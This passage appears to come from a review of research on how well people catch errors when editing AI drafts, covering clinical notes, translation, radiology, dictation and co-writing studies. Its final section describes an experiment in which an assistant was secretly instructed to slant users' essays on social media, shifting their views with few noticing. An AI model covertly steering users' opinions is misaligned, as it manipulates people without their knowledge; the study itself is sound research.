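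The evidence for the unedited drafts' advantage is weak. The raters saw each unedited draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, and may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first viewing, the edited drafts were still more concise than the unedited ones, but the two no longer differed significantly in completeness or correctness. The edited drafts' lead over the handwritten notes shrank on every measure except completeness, and only the difference in clinical usefulness remained significant. The raters also agreed only weakly about correctness (0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement). The physicians always wrote their notes by hand first, so they already knew the cases when they started editing.

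Other evidence suggests that clinicians' own notes are a weak standard of comparison. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' notes on 53 consultations with the transcripts. Every note had at least one discrepancy that mattered, and the average was 10.7. Over half of all discrepancies, large and small, were missing facts. Outright errors came next, followed by lost hedges, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. So clinicians also overstate things without a model's help. These figures warrant some caution because language models did most of the judging, the lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems, and a good note can properly leave out much of what people said.

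### Correcting a machine's translation

Translators have been correcting machine output for much longer than doctors have. They call this *post-editing*, and they work with the original text beside the translation so they can check every sentence against it.

*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared professional translators with experts in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The errors came from the machine translation itself, and annotators classified what the editors did with each one. Catch rates can be calculated from these counts by treating only properly corrected errors as caught.

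| | Language-processing experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the machine's text | 353 | 358 |
| Corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left alone | 68 | 131 |
| New errors added | 33 | 26 |
| Errors in the finished text | 131 | 190 |

Even with the source text in front of them, the translators left more than a third of the errors untouched. The experts caught more errors but also added more, and a quarter of the errors in their finished texts were ones they had introduced. The paper reports no statistically significant difference between the groups, so it doesn't show that computer scientists make better post-editors.

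Both groups did better than the physicians did with patient messages. This may be because post-editing forces people to read the text sentence by sentence, but the errors also differed in kind. A clumsy technical term in a translation is much easier to notice than an invented diagnosis.

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, planted 13 critical errors, about one per 670 words of the English source, in translations that professionals then edited. They negated statements, reversed the sense of adjectives, altered numbers and garbled acronyms. They mainly wanted to know whether highlighting suspect words helps, and they report that most of the planted errors were identified under all three kinds of highlighting. This doesn't give a catch rate for translators who read without highlights. The choice of errors is still informative, because anyone who reads both languages can verify each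 one.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments clearly distinguishes between factual errors, omissions and overstatements. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because the case for human review depends on people catching all three.

In the patient-message simulation, Biro and colleagues classed the errors as objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of each, and contrast this with language models reviewing clinical notes. Given a flawed note and a clean copy, the models scored the flawed one lower in 79% to 94% of cases when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when something was missing, where chance would give 50%. Fox and colleagues suggest that people also miss omissions, but no more often than they miss other errors.

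They call the comparison only indicative, and even that may overstate its value, because four errors and 20 physicians are too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The two omissions were also unusual. The ketoacidosis draft left out the diagnosis and told the parents it was a stomach virus, so a physician who disagreed had something on the page to object to. When a summary of a drug trial drops "though not in patients over 65", the reviewer has no such prompt, since every remaining word is correct.

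In three audits cited by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in notes written by AI systems that listen to consultations. Few experiments plant omissions, perhaps partly because it is difficult to do. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Almost a third of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place.

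They also had to decide which omissions were serious, because counting every missing detail as an error would penalize editors for leaving out things that no reader needs. Two models that graded the same details without guidance agreed barely more often than chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair, given written criteria, reached 0.66.

Experimenters can easily plant an overstatement by deleting "may", but overstatements are hard to score when readers disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. Experimenters could avoid this problem by setting the standard in advance, for instance by using medical summaries in which "may" stands for a formal rating of low certainty.

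The claim that editors catch wrong facts more readily than lost nuance is a plausible guess until someone reports results from a test of it. In a simple experiment, researchers could take a sentence like the one about the migraine drug and change its number in one version, delete its hedge in another and drop its exception in a third. They could then give each version to a different group of reviewers, along with the original study.

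### Whether experience protects a reviewer

Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of expertise more directly, although on images instead of text. In their experiment, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A computer system suggested a grade for each image, and the researchers had made 12 of its 40 suggestions wrong.

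According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggested grade was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced readers, so even the most experienced group got most of these images wrong.

The 45.5% figure doesn't measure how often an expert editor would catch errors. The radiologists gave one answer per image on a fixed scale, after the system had offered its own. An editor faces dozens of claims on a page and isn't asked about each one, which could make editing harder. But an editor who doubts a number can often look it up, while a radiologist has to decide from the image. The fall from 80% also compares results with good and bad advice, so it overstates the harm from bad advice if the radiologists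 would have found the images difficult without any advice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), and on some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false mark. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and was 19 both times for very experienced readers.

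Experience protected readers completely in the aneurysm study and only partly in the other experiment. The aneurysm study had only nine readers, so each group was tiny, and a different set of experts might have been misled. The tasks also differed, and rejecting a mark on a normal artery may be easier than choosing between neighbouring grades of suspicion. Still, both results agree with the discharge notes, where only the least experienced physician kept the reference to a nonexistent splint.

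The kind of experience probably also matters. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's erroneous advice. Knowing that models make mistakes is different from knowing the subject well enough to recognise one. The 20 physicians in the message simulation were practising doctors, and presumably all of them could have described ketoacidosis if asked, but they had no reason to think of it while reading a reassuring draft.

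In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology trainees received wrong estimates of risk from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where they had graded the image correctly, they still changed their plan for the patient to match the model's estimate. A wrong grade with the right plan occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. A reviewer who gets every fact right can apparently still adopt the model's conclusion. An editor might similarly correct the figures in a draft but leave its recommendation alone, though nobody in this study was editing text.

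### Test conditions and ordinary work

Experimenters plant many errors because they would otherwise need thousands of drafts. In the message simulation, 22% of the drafts were faulty. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an oncology simulation in which about 7% of a model's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. If attention fades as errors become rarer, reviewers in that setting would catch a smaller share than the physicians did.

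With a better model, reviewers might catch a smaller share of faulty drafts and still send patients fewer faulty replies. If 22 of every 100 drafts are faulty and reviewers catch a third of them, about 15 faulty replies go out. If a better model produces only 7 faulty drafts and reviewers catch one in ten, about 6 go out.

Whether the planted rate is realistic also depends on the kind of error. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation of 100 clinical summaries by a Google model, in which 2 summaries contained fabrications and 25 had omissions. Among the Korean discharge notes, 1 in 50 contained fabrications and 6 in 50 had omissions. A planted rate of one faulty draft in five is therefore far too high for fabrications but about right for omissions. In the oncology letters of *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board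 Patients*, 5 of 25 had at least one critical error under a plain prompt, and 10 of 25 did when the prompt included an expert's text as an example. A reviewer who met errors that often would be unlikely to grow complacent.

The 50 drafts of discharge notes contained only one fabrication, and five of the six physicians caught it, which is mildly encouraging.

Time pressure should make reviewers miss more errors in ordinary work than in experiments. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, which draws on research into automation bias, lists heavy workload, complex tasks and limited time among the conditions that make people accept a computer's advice. Few experiments reproduce the time pressure of a busy clinic. But a bad reply to an invented patient harms no one, and a doctor who knows the patient might read the message more carefully. Doctors in live use can also discard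 a draft and start again. It's hard to say which of these effects is larger.

People who know that researchers are watching might also check more carefully than usual, which would make the published catch rates too high, even the rate of one-third. However, suspicion doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from accepting errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

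The reviewers in all these experiments were also correcting text that they hadn't written. People missed many errors in such text before language models existed. In a 1986 study, expert writers detected only 58% of the problems planted in a coach's letter. Someone who asks a model to tighten their own paragraph has the advantage of knowing what it was meant to say, but that knowledge can also make a change harder to see.

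The Korean physicians were perhaps halfway between the two, because they had described the same cases in their own words before they saw the drafts. Five of the six produced edited notes that were closer in wording to the model's draft than to what they had written that day. This could be harmless, since the drafts were good and the physicians were in a hurry. But it suggests that writing their own version first does little to keep physicians from adopting the model's wording, even when it helps them notice a made-up detail such as the splint.

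## What people change in model drafts at work: records of edits

Experimenters know where the errors in a draft are, so they can count the ones an editor misses, but their samples are small and their patients are often invented. Everyday work produces far more material, and many programs keep both the model's draft and the version that somebody signed. A comparison of the two, called an *edit log*, shows every word the editor added, removed or replaced.

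A log can't show which errors the editor missed. Suppose two doctors each correct ten errors in a draft. If one draft contained ten errors and the other thirty, the catch rates are 100% and 33%, but both logs show ten corrections. A logged change can also introduce an error, such as replacing a correct dose with a wrong one. To calculate a catch rate, researchers have to check both the draft and the edited version against a record of what happened, such as a recording, and few have done so.

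### Notes drafted from recorded consultations

Many American clinics now use *ambient AI*, software that transcribes a consultation and drafts the clinical note with a language model. The clinician then edits and signs the draft. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The notes date from September 2024 to August 2025 and cover 33 specialties.

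A program aligned each draft with its final version and found 1,804 changes: 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions. A changed word means little on its own, so the researchers expanded each change to the full sentence or sentences around it, producing 713 edited passages. Eight coders then labelled what the edits in each passage were about.

| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
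|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Names and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Lay or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy or politeness | 3.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a passage could have several labels. One clinician changed a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg. Other clinicians corrected the side of the body or changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit.

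Clinicians evidently do edit the substance of these drafts. The 40% figure for tests and orders covers any edit that added, removed or altered information about a test, whether the draft was wrong or only lacked detail, so it isn't an error rate. Cardiologists, for example, added how much exercise a patient could manage before symptoms began. The researchers also found that clinicians often shortened and reorganised notes, but the coding had no label for either, so the table undercounts edits to form.

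Some of the labels were debatable, and the coders' agreement was only moderate (0.57, where 1 is perfect). For example, the researchers classified a change from "a disintegrating disc" to "a bulging disc" as a move from lay language to medical terminology. But a disc can bulge without disintegrating, so the clinician may have been correcting a factual error.

Only 29 passages involved a change in certainty. Typical edits changed "due to" to "likely due to", or "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious" disease. The low number could mean that the drafts rarely overstated anything or that clinicians rarely noticed when they did. It may also be an undercount, since edits about whether a condition was established or still under evaluation could have been classified under diagnosis.

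Guo and colleagues had no access to the recordings and didn't check whether either version was correct. They sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study can't show how many drafts clinicians signed unchanged.

### The clinicians' reasons

Much the same team, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), then asked clinicians why they edit. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* draws on 30 interviews in early 2026 with users of one product, Abridge, at the same health system. The interviewers showed the clinicians examples of edits and asked what might have prompted each one.

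Several clinicians described drafts that confused the speakers. If a relative, an interpreter or a colleague was in the room, the software could attribute their words or circumstances to the patient. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's. Another included a discussion of somebody else's chemotherapy orders, which a nurse had come in to talk about. The clinician who was there can correct such errors from memory, but a doctor who reads the uncorrected note a year later has no reason to doubt that the patient had a transplant.

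Small differences in wording could also change the clinical meaning. Clinicians mentioned errors in the names of less common medicines, including chemotherapy infusions, and blamed some of them on accents and unclear audio. One clinician prescribes certain drugs for an overactive bladder, but the drafts made them look like an inappropriate treatment for recurrent urinary infections. Checking only the names of the drugs and conditions would not have caught this error.

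Clinicians also often had to restore negative findings. The drafts had left out exchanges in which the clinician asked about a symptom or a history of cancer and the patient said no. A doctor may have ruled out a disease because of that answer, so omitting it removes part of the argument for the diagnosis.

Changes to certainty came up much more often in the interviews than in the edit log. According to the paper's list of participants, 17 of the 30 described adjusting how certain a draft sounded. One complained that the software recorded "possibly this" as definite. Another had to say aloud that tests were meant to confirm a diagnosis, or the draft would present it as confirmed. However, the interviewers' examples included edits of this kind, so some of the 17 might not have raised the subject unprompted.

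Adding a hedge to a draft can make it less accurate. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently. If a clinician is sure that a patient doesn't have lupus, the blunter draft reports that belief more accurately than the edited one. In a log, this edit looks the same as one that restores a "possibly" the draft had left out.

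Clinicians also prevented errors before the software produced a draft. When a patient pointed to a rash, one clinician would say aloud which arm it was on, and another summarised the consultation at the end so that the software would capture it. Logs do not record this work, or most of the views of people who gave up on the software. The interviews also leave out most of those views, because the team recruited mainly from clinicians who had used the software in more than 50 consultations.

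### Dictated notes checked against the recording

The best evidence that human correction can work comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of voice technology in dentistry and medicine, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016.

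Each percentage is the share of notes with at least one such error. Professional medical transcriptionists corrected the software's text, and then the physicians reviewed and signed it.

| | Software's text | After the transcriptionist | After the physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
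| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |

To count the errors, Zhou and colleagues had a student transcribe each recording, replaying it at different speeds. The student also consulted the transcriptionist's version, so the count may miss a few errors that both made. Those few would not explain a reduction from 468 clinically significant errors to 21, which occurred in real notes during ordinary work.

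The signed notes had about 0.3 errors per 100 words, compared with 0.45 in typed notes from an earlier study by the same team. The comparison is loose because the sets of notes were different, but it suggests that the corrected notes had no more errors than notes people write unaided. Few other results come as close to showing that people correct drafts reliably.

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors. They evidently worked from the recording, since they marked words they couldn't make out with a row of question marks. The physicians then removed about half of the remaining errors, and the study doesn't mention them listening to the recording. O'Kane and colleagues cite the overall result in a passage on editing by clinicians without mentioning the transcriptionists, so a reader could easily attribute the whole improvement to doctors checking their own notes.

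Some of the physicians can't have checked carefully, because sixteen signed notes still contained the transcriptionists' question marks marking missing words. In three of these notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

The errors in 2016 also differed from a language model's. Speech recognition often produced nonsense that a careful reader can spot without the recording, such as "cereal" for "serial" in the name of an examination. Language models tend to make mistakes that read well. But some of the 2016 errors were fluent too, as when "the patient disagreed" became "the patient did agree". In another note, a physician had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

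That example fits the common view that omissions are harder to spot than other errors. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that they may be, citing simulations in which consequential errors persisted, but give no catch rates for omissions and other errors side by side. The counts in Zhou and colleagues allow a rough comparison:

| | Reduction by transcriptionists | Further reduction by physicians |
|---|---|---|
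| Missing words | 94% | 24% |
| Added words | 96% | 18% |
| All other errors | 94% | 39% |

The physicians removed a smaller share of missing words than of wrong ones, as one would expect. They did no better with words that the software had added, though, so absence can't be the whole explanation. The transcriptionists removed nearly the same share of every kind, presumably because a missing word is obvious to someone who has just heard it. (All of these are net figures, because a reviewer can also introduce errors.)

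Unlike a missing word, which often breaks the sentence, a missing fact may leave no trace. The comparison still gives some reason to think that omissions are hard to spot mainly for people who read only the draft.

Notes drafted by ambient AI usually lack both advantages of the 2016 notes, because the clinician is often the only reviewer and may have no recording to consult. O'Kane and colleagues note that products differ in how long they keep the audio, and that NHS England guidance recommends deleting it automatically where appropriate. There are good privacy reasons to delete the audio, but the clinician must then check the note from memory.

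### Draft replies to patients

A clinician who receives a draft reply to a patient's message can also reject it and start again. This is a form of correction, since it removes every error in the draft at once, but a log of edited drafts doesn't include it. Studies of live use do count rejections. Hu and colleagues reviewed seven of these studies, all using GPT-4 inside Epic, a widely used medical records system where clinicians choose between "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply".

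Clinicians mostly chose a blank reply over the model's draft. In three pilots, they used 12%, 17.5% and about 20% of the drafts. In the second pilot, use later rose to 35.8%, but by then 17 nurses had joined the 27 physicians. Nurses elsewhere were more enthusiastic about such drafts than doctors were, so the addition of nurses may partly explain the rise.

In the same pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. That is about one in seven of the drafts they used if the percentage is of all drafts, or one in forty if it is only of those they used. Both rates are much lower than in the simulation with planted errors, where 35% to 45% of physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because clinicians in the pilot could skip drafts they disliked and probably used the better ones.

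The pilots measured how much clinicians changed the drafts, not the errors they missed, so even heavily edited drafts could still contain errors. In examples from another pilot, physicians kept the pleasantries in a draft but rewrote much of the substance. This is a sensible way to divide the work if the physician can tell which parts are substance.

The drafts saved little measurable time. Two of the studies found no change in how long clinicians took to reply, and one of them found that clinicians spent longer reading and sent longer replies. Yet clinicians in one pilot reported less exhaustion, and in another 72% believed the drafts could reduce their mental load, while 41% believed they could save time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covers research up to September 2025, similarly found low use, a near-universal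 need for edits and inconsistent time savings.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and clinicians may well accept more drafts from a better model.

### What professional writers changed

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 professional writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 edits and gave a reason for each. These models all date from 2024, so the faults the writers found may not be typical of current models.

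Before the main study, eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described the faults in their own words. The researchers merged the roughly 50 descriptions into a list of seven reasons for editing. In that study, awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%. The rest addressed overwrought prose, a lack of specific detail and inconsistent tenses.

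None of the categories covers a false or overstated claim. The writers could choose "Other", but they did so only ten times. This is unsurprising for the 77% of paragraphs that were literary fiction, in which a sentence can't easily be wrong about the world. But the rest included travel and food writing about real places and people. One instruction was about how a named restaurateur had reinvented a Japanese fruit sandwich. The models were given only the instruction, so unless a model had learned the story in training, it would have had to invent some of it. The writers' task was to improve the prose, so the log can't show whether they would have noticed invented details.

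Chakrabarty and colleagues also estimated how often the edits changed the meaning. They excluded deletions and classed 70% of the remaining 6,468 edits as meaning-preserving. They counted an edit as meaning-preserving if its BERTScore was above 0.6. BERTScore computes an embedding for every word, matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, and averages the similarities.

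Like the measures in the study of student essays, this score barely changes when a small edit alters a claim. If an editor deletes "may" from a 20-word sentence, and the other 19 words match perfectly but "may" matches nothing, the average for the original sentence is still 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95. In practice the deletion would also slightly change the neighbouring words' numbers, but the score would stay far above 0.6. Deleting "not" has much the same effect on the score.

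The measure also classes some larger changes as meaning-preserving. In one original sentence, a woman looks down a hallway and suddenly notices how quiet it is for a Tuesday evening. The edited version says only that it was "eerily quiet for a Tuesday evening". The edit removes the woman and her realisation and makes the quiet sinister, yet the pair's score of 0.79 met the cut-off. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose this cut-off after looking at 100 edits and concede that it is "quite a fuzzy/arbitrary distinction". The 70% is therefore best read as the share of edits that stayed fairly close to the original wording.

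### Style and claims

In the two large logs, the clinicians' edits were mostly about clinical content, and the writers' edits were nearly all about style. These results seem to conflict on whether editors attend to style at the expense of claims, but the clinicians were responsible for a medical record, the writers were paid to improve prose, and the researchers' categories suited each job. Neither log shows what the editors would have caught if they had spent their time differently.

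Both studies treat hedges as a matter of style. Guo and colleagues group certainty with politeness. One of the writers advised Chakrabarty and colleagues that "seem to" is usually inelegant, so "amplified" is better than "seemed to amplify" unless there is some specific doubt. That exception matters a good deal outside fiction, because an editor who forgets it will turn a cautious claim into a definite one while believing they have only tidied the sentence.

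In the interviews, 26 of the 30 clinicians gave professional tone or easier reading as a reason for editing, and 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. These figures count the clinicians who mentioned each reason, but don't measure the time spent on each kind of edit. A clinician might spend ten seconds correcting a wrong dose and five minutes on the layout. Time spent on style isn't necessarily wasted, because an editor has to read a clumsy sentence to rewrite it.

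Researchers could learn more from existing logs if they kept the recordings, with patients' consent, and had somebody mark the errors of meaning in each draft. They could then count how many of the sentences that clinicians edited only for style still contained an error. A clinician who changed "pain" to "myalgia" but left the symptom attributed to the wrong person, for example, would clearly have attended to style and missed an error of meaning.

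An experiment would better separate cause from coincidence. Researchers could plant the same errors of meaning in a polished draft and a clumsy one, and randomly assign each editor to one of the two. If fixing style leaves editors less time to check claims, more errors should survive in the clumsy draft. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough one, in which case more errors should survive in the polished draft. Both effects could occur at once and cancel out. Giving only some editors a strict time limit would help to separate the two effects, because time spent on style should matter much less to editors who have plenty of it.

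## Whether writers notice that a text has moved away from them

For many overstatements and stance shifts, the writer's own judgement is the only check, because nobody else knows exactly what the writer believes.

Writers can fail to notice that a text differs from what they think. Working on the text can also change what they think, which leaves no difference to notice. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly by paying people to write short texts online.

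### Editing until it sounds right

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, University of Maryland, 2026) tested whether people could edit a model's draft into their own style. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed the work of 81. Each participant chose six personal writing tasks from a list of eight that included wedding vows, a eulogy and an apology to someone close. Participants wrote two of the texts alone. For each of the other four, they listed the details they wanted to include, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a draft of about 150 words, and they spent at least two minutes editing the draft to sound like them.

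The researchers measured style with LUAR, a program that produces embeddings. Unlike the embeddings in the study of student essays, LUAR's are meant to be similar when two texts have the same author, even if the subjects differ. The researchers chose it over five other programs because it was best at recognising their participants. Given one text that a participant had written alone, it picked out that person's other text from 81 candidates 45% of the time. It was therefore wrong more often than right, but guessing would succeed only about 1% of the time, so LUAR clearly detects something personal.

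Editing made the drafts more like the participants' own writing, but they still resembled the model's at least as much. The table gives estimated averages for the 79% of drafts where the participant gave personal style the highest importance rating. A score of 1 would mean LUAR detected no difference in style.

| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the participant's own unassisted texts | 0.51 | 0.56 |
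| Similarity to texts by the model | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The edits narrowed the gap between the two scores from 0.22 to 0.13. The edited texts were also more similar to other participants' edited texts than to anything their own editors had written alone.

The participants, however, rated their edited texts as just as representative of their personal style as the texts they had written themselves. The difference on a five-point scale was 0.01 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings varied), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.19, so the study probably didn't miss a large difference. Participants rated the unedited drafts about half a standard deviation lower, so they weren't just being polite. Their ratings rose with LUAR's scores, but the correlation was only 0.24, so the scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in a person's ratings.

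Baumler and colleagues suggest that participants may have overlooked signs of the model's style, or that LUAR may measure things people don't regard as part of their style. The edits give some support to both explanations. Participants removed 23% of the drafts' 254 em dashes, which many people now associate with chatbots. Words such as "exploring" and "guiding" are much more common in the model's writing than in the participants', but participants removed each word only twice, although each appeared 15 to 30 times in the drafts.

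On the other hand, LUAR's similarity score can partly reflect typing habits, which a person could reasonably ignore when judging whether a eulogy sounds like them. One participant never put a space after a comma. When they added two lines containing their usual punctuation and a typing error to a draft, its score for similarity to their own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. With those lines tidied up, it rose only to 0.70, so typing habits accounted for more than two-fifths of the increase.

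Parts of the design probably made the gap between the ratings and the measurements look larger than it was. The researchers told participants they would get a $3 bonus only if their style was consistent throughout, which gave participants a reason to say that the edited texts sounded like them. (Everyone received the bonus.) The unassisted and edited texts were also for different tasks, and the same person may write very different wedding vows and thank-you notes. Separately, the finding that participants rated both kinds of text equally was exploratory; the researchers hadn't committed to testing it before they collected the data.

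The design could also have made participants look better at editing than people usually are. The researchers excluded anyone who never edited a draft, although some of those people may have been the most easily satisfied. They also asked participants to focus on style, which someone writing in a hurry may not think about.

### From style to meaning

The Maryland result is only indirect evidence about errors of meaning, because a text can say exactly what the writer means in somebody else's style, as a good translation does, or sound just like the writer and still be wrong. Two of the printed examples show how poor a guide style can be to meaning.

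One participant was apologising for shouting at a friend in a restaurant. The draft explained the outburst with "I felt you dismissed my worries about my job", and the participant put "(wrongly)" before "felt", which turned an excuse into an admission of fault. The participant also changed "behavior" to "behaviour". Together, the participant's edits raised LUAR's similarity score by 0.20, but the score doesn't show which edits changed the meaning.

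Another participant, editing a draft of wedding vows, replaced "quick wit" with "love" in the list of the partner's qualities. If the partner isn't especially witty, that edit corrected an error of meaning. Yet the edited vows scored slightly lower than the draft for similarity to the participant's own writing.

Participants did notice some factual errors, and reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, for example by changing "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". That is high, given that the experiment had participants supply the details themselves so that their edits would be about style. But nobody counted the factual errors in the drafts, so we don't know what share of them participants caught. Participants had also made up the details to protect their privacy, and people may be better at spotting errors about their real lives.

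People who miss differences in style would probably miss some changes of meaning but not others. Few people could describe how they use commas, but most know whether they have forgiven a friend and would surely notice a letter that said the opposite. How firmly a text states a claim is closer to style. Whether someone writes "I think", "perhaps" or nothing at all depends partly on what they believe and partly on habits they may never have noticed. If the Maryland result carries over to meaning, it most likely applies to small changes in firmness.

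### Essays about money and happiness

The user trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* comes closer to measuring meaning, because the researchers looked at which side people's essays took. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and 55 to write with a chatbot based on gpt-4o-mini, which participants could use however they liked.

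The researchers classed 28 of the 55 people as light users, because they said that the model had generated less than 40% of their text and their chat transcripts matched this. These included 12 who refused to let the model generate any of their essay. The other 27 people were heavy users. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or neutral.

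The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the group without a model. If 40% of the essays in the group without a model were neutral, for example, about 68% of those by heavy users would be. The paper's introduction describes the result as "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays", which a reader could easily take to mean that seven essays in ten had switched from taking a side to staying neutral.

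Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group did, so unlike the Maryland participants, they noticed that something had changed. One likely reason for the difference is that the Maryland participants had to edit every draft towards their own style, while heavy users in this trial could paste in the model's text without editing it. Yet heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group, and reported about as much struggle in writing them. This suggests that noticing an unfamiliar voice doesn't necessarily make people want to change it. Leaving it unchanged may be sensible for a paid essay on money and happiness.

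The trial is weaker evidence that the model changed anyone's stance. It randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written something neutral without it. The fair test of the model's effect would compare all 45 people who had no access to the model with all 55 who did.

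As an illustration, if 40% of both the control group and the light users wrote neutral essays, and 68% of the heavy users did, the figure for everyone with access to the model would be about 54%. In a trial of this size, that difference of 14 percentage points from the control group could easily arise by chance.

Light users resembled the control group in their ratings and in where their essays fell on a map of embeddings. The researchers take this as evidence that people can use a model for information or advice without distorting their writing. But light users chose how they worked, and may have been people with more to say. Some of them also used much of the model's wording. One light user's draft began by asking whether the saying "Money can't buy happiness" was "truly factual". The finished essay opened with the model's replacement, word for word, including a new sentence about "various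 factors in an individual's life".

The paper concludes that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their actual opinions, though the researchers didn't measure those opinions. Their questionnaire before the task asked about attitudes to AI, writing habits and confidence, but not about money and happiness. Afterwards, participants rated whether the essay was in their voice and could comment on how well it reflected their views, but they didn't rate whether they agreed with it. A heavy user who wrote a neutral essay may have been neutral all along, or may have had a strong opinion that the essay left out.

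Using GPT-4o as the judge adds further doubt. Many of the essays that people wrote alone also took a qualified position. One said money can lead to happiness "for some people", which could be classified as either an argument for money or neutral. A model might classify such essays differently when the prose is tidy and gives each side a paragraph. A few human judges who didn't know which group each essay came from could have shown whether this mattered.

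### Assistants with a slant

One would hope that writers who start with a clear opinion would notice a text arguing against it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested this with a deliberately one-sided model. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. Two other groups used an assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. The assistant's model, a version of GPT-3, had hidden instructions to argue that social media was good when helping one group and bad when helping the other.

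A separate group of 500 people judged the view expressed in each sentence of the participants' texts. Participants whose assistant was slanted in favour of social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those whose assistant was slanted against it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Laziness can explain only part of this. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted 11.5% whole from the model. The effect was larger among people who finished in under 160 seconds, as one would expect if some accepted suggestions to save time. It was smaller but still clear among those who spent four to six minutes writing about five sentences.

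Participants then answered a survey about social media without the assistant. In the control group, 35% said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The two assistants each shifted opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations, in opposite directions. The effect was modest, and most people probably gave the same answers as they would have if they had not used an assistant, but the task took only about six minutes.

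Few participants recognised the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the model said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced, and only about 20% of them thought that the assistant had influenced their argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed. Participants were thus more likely to report influence when the model supported a view they already held, which is the less worrying kind of influence.

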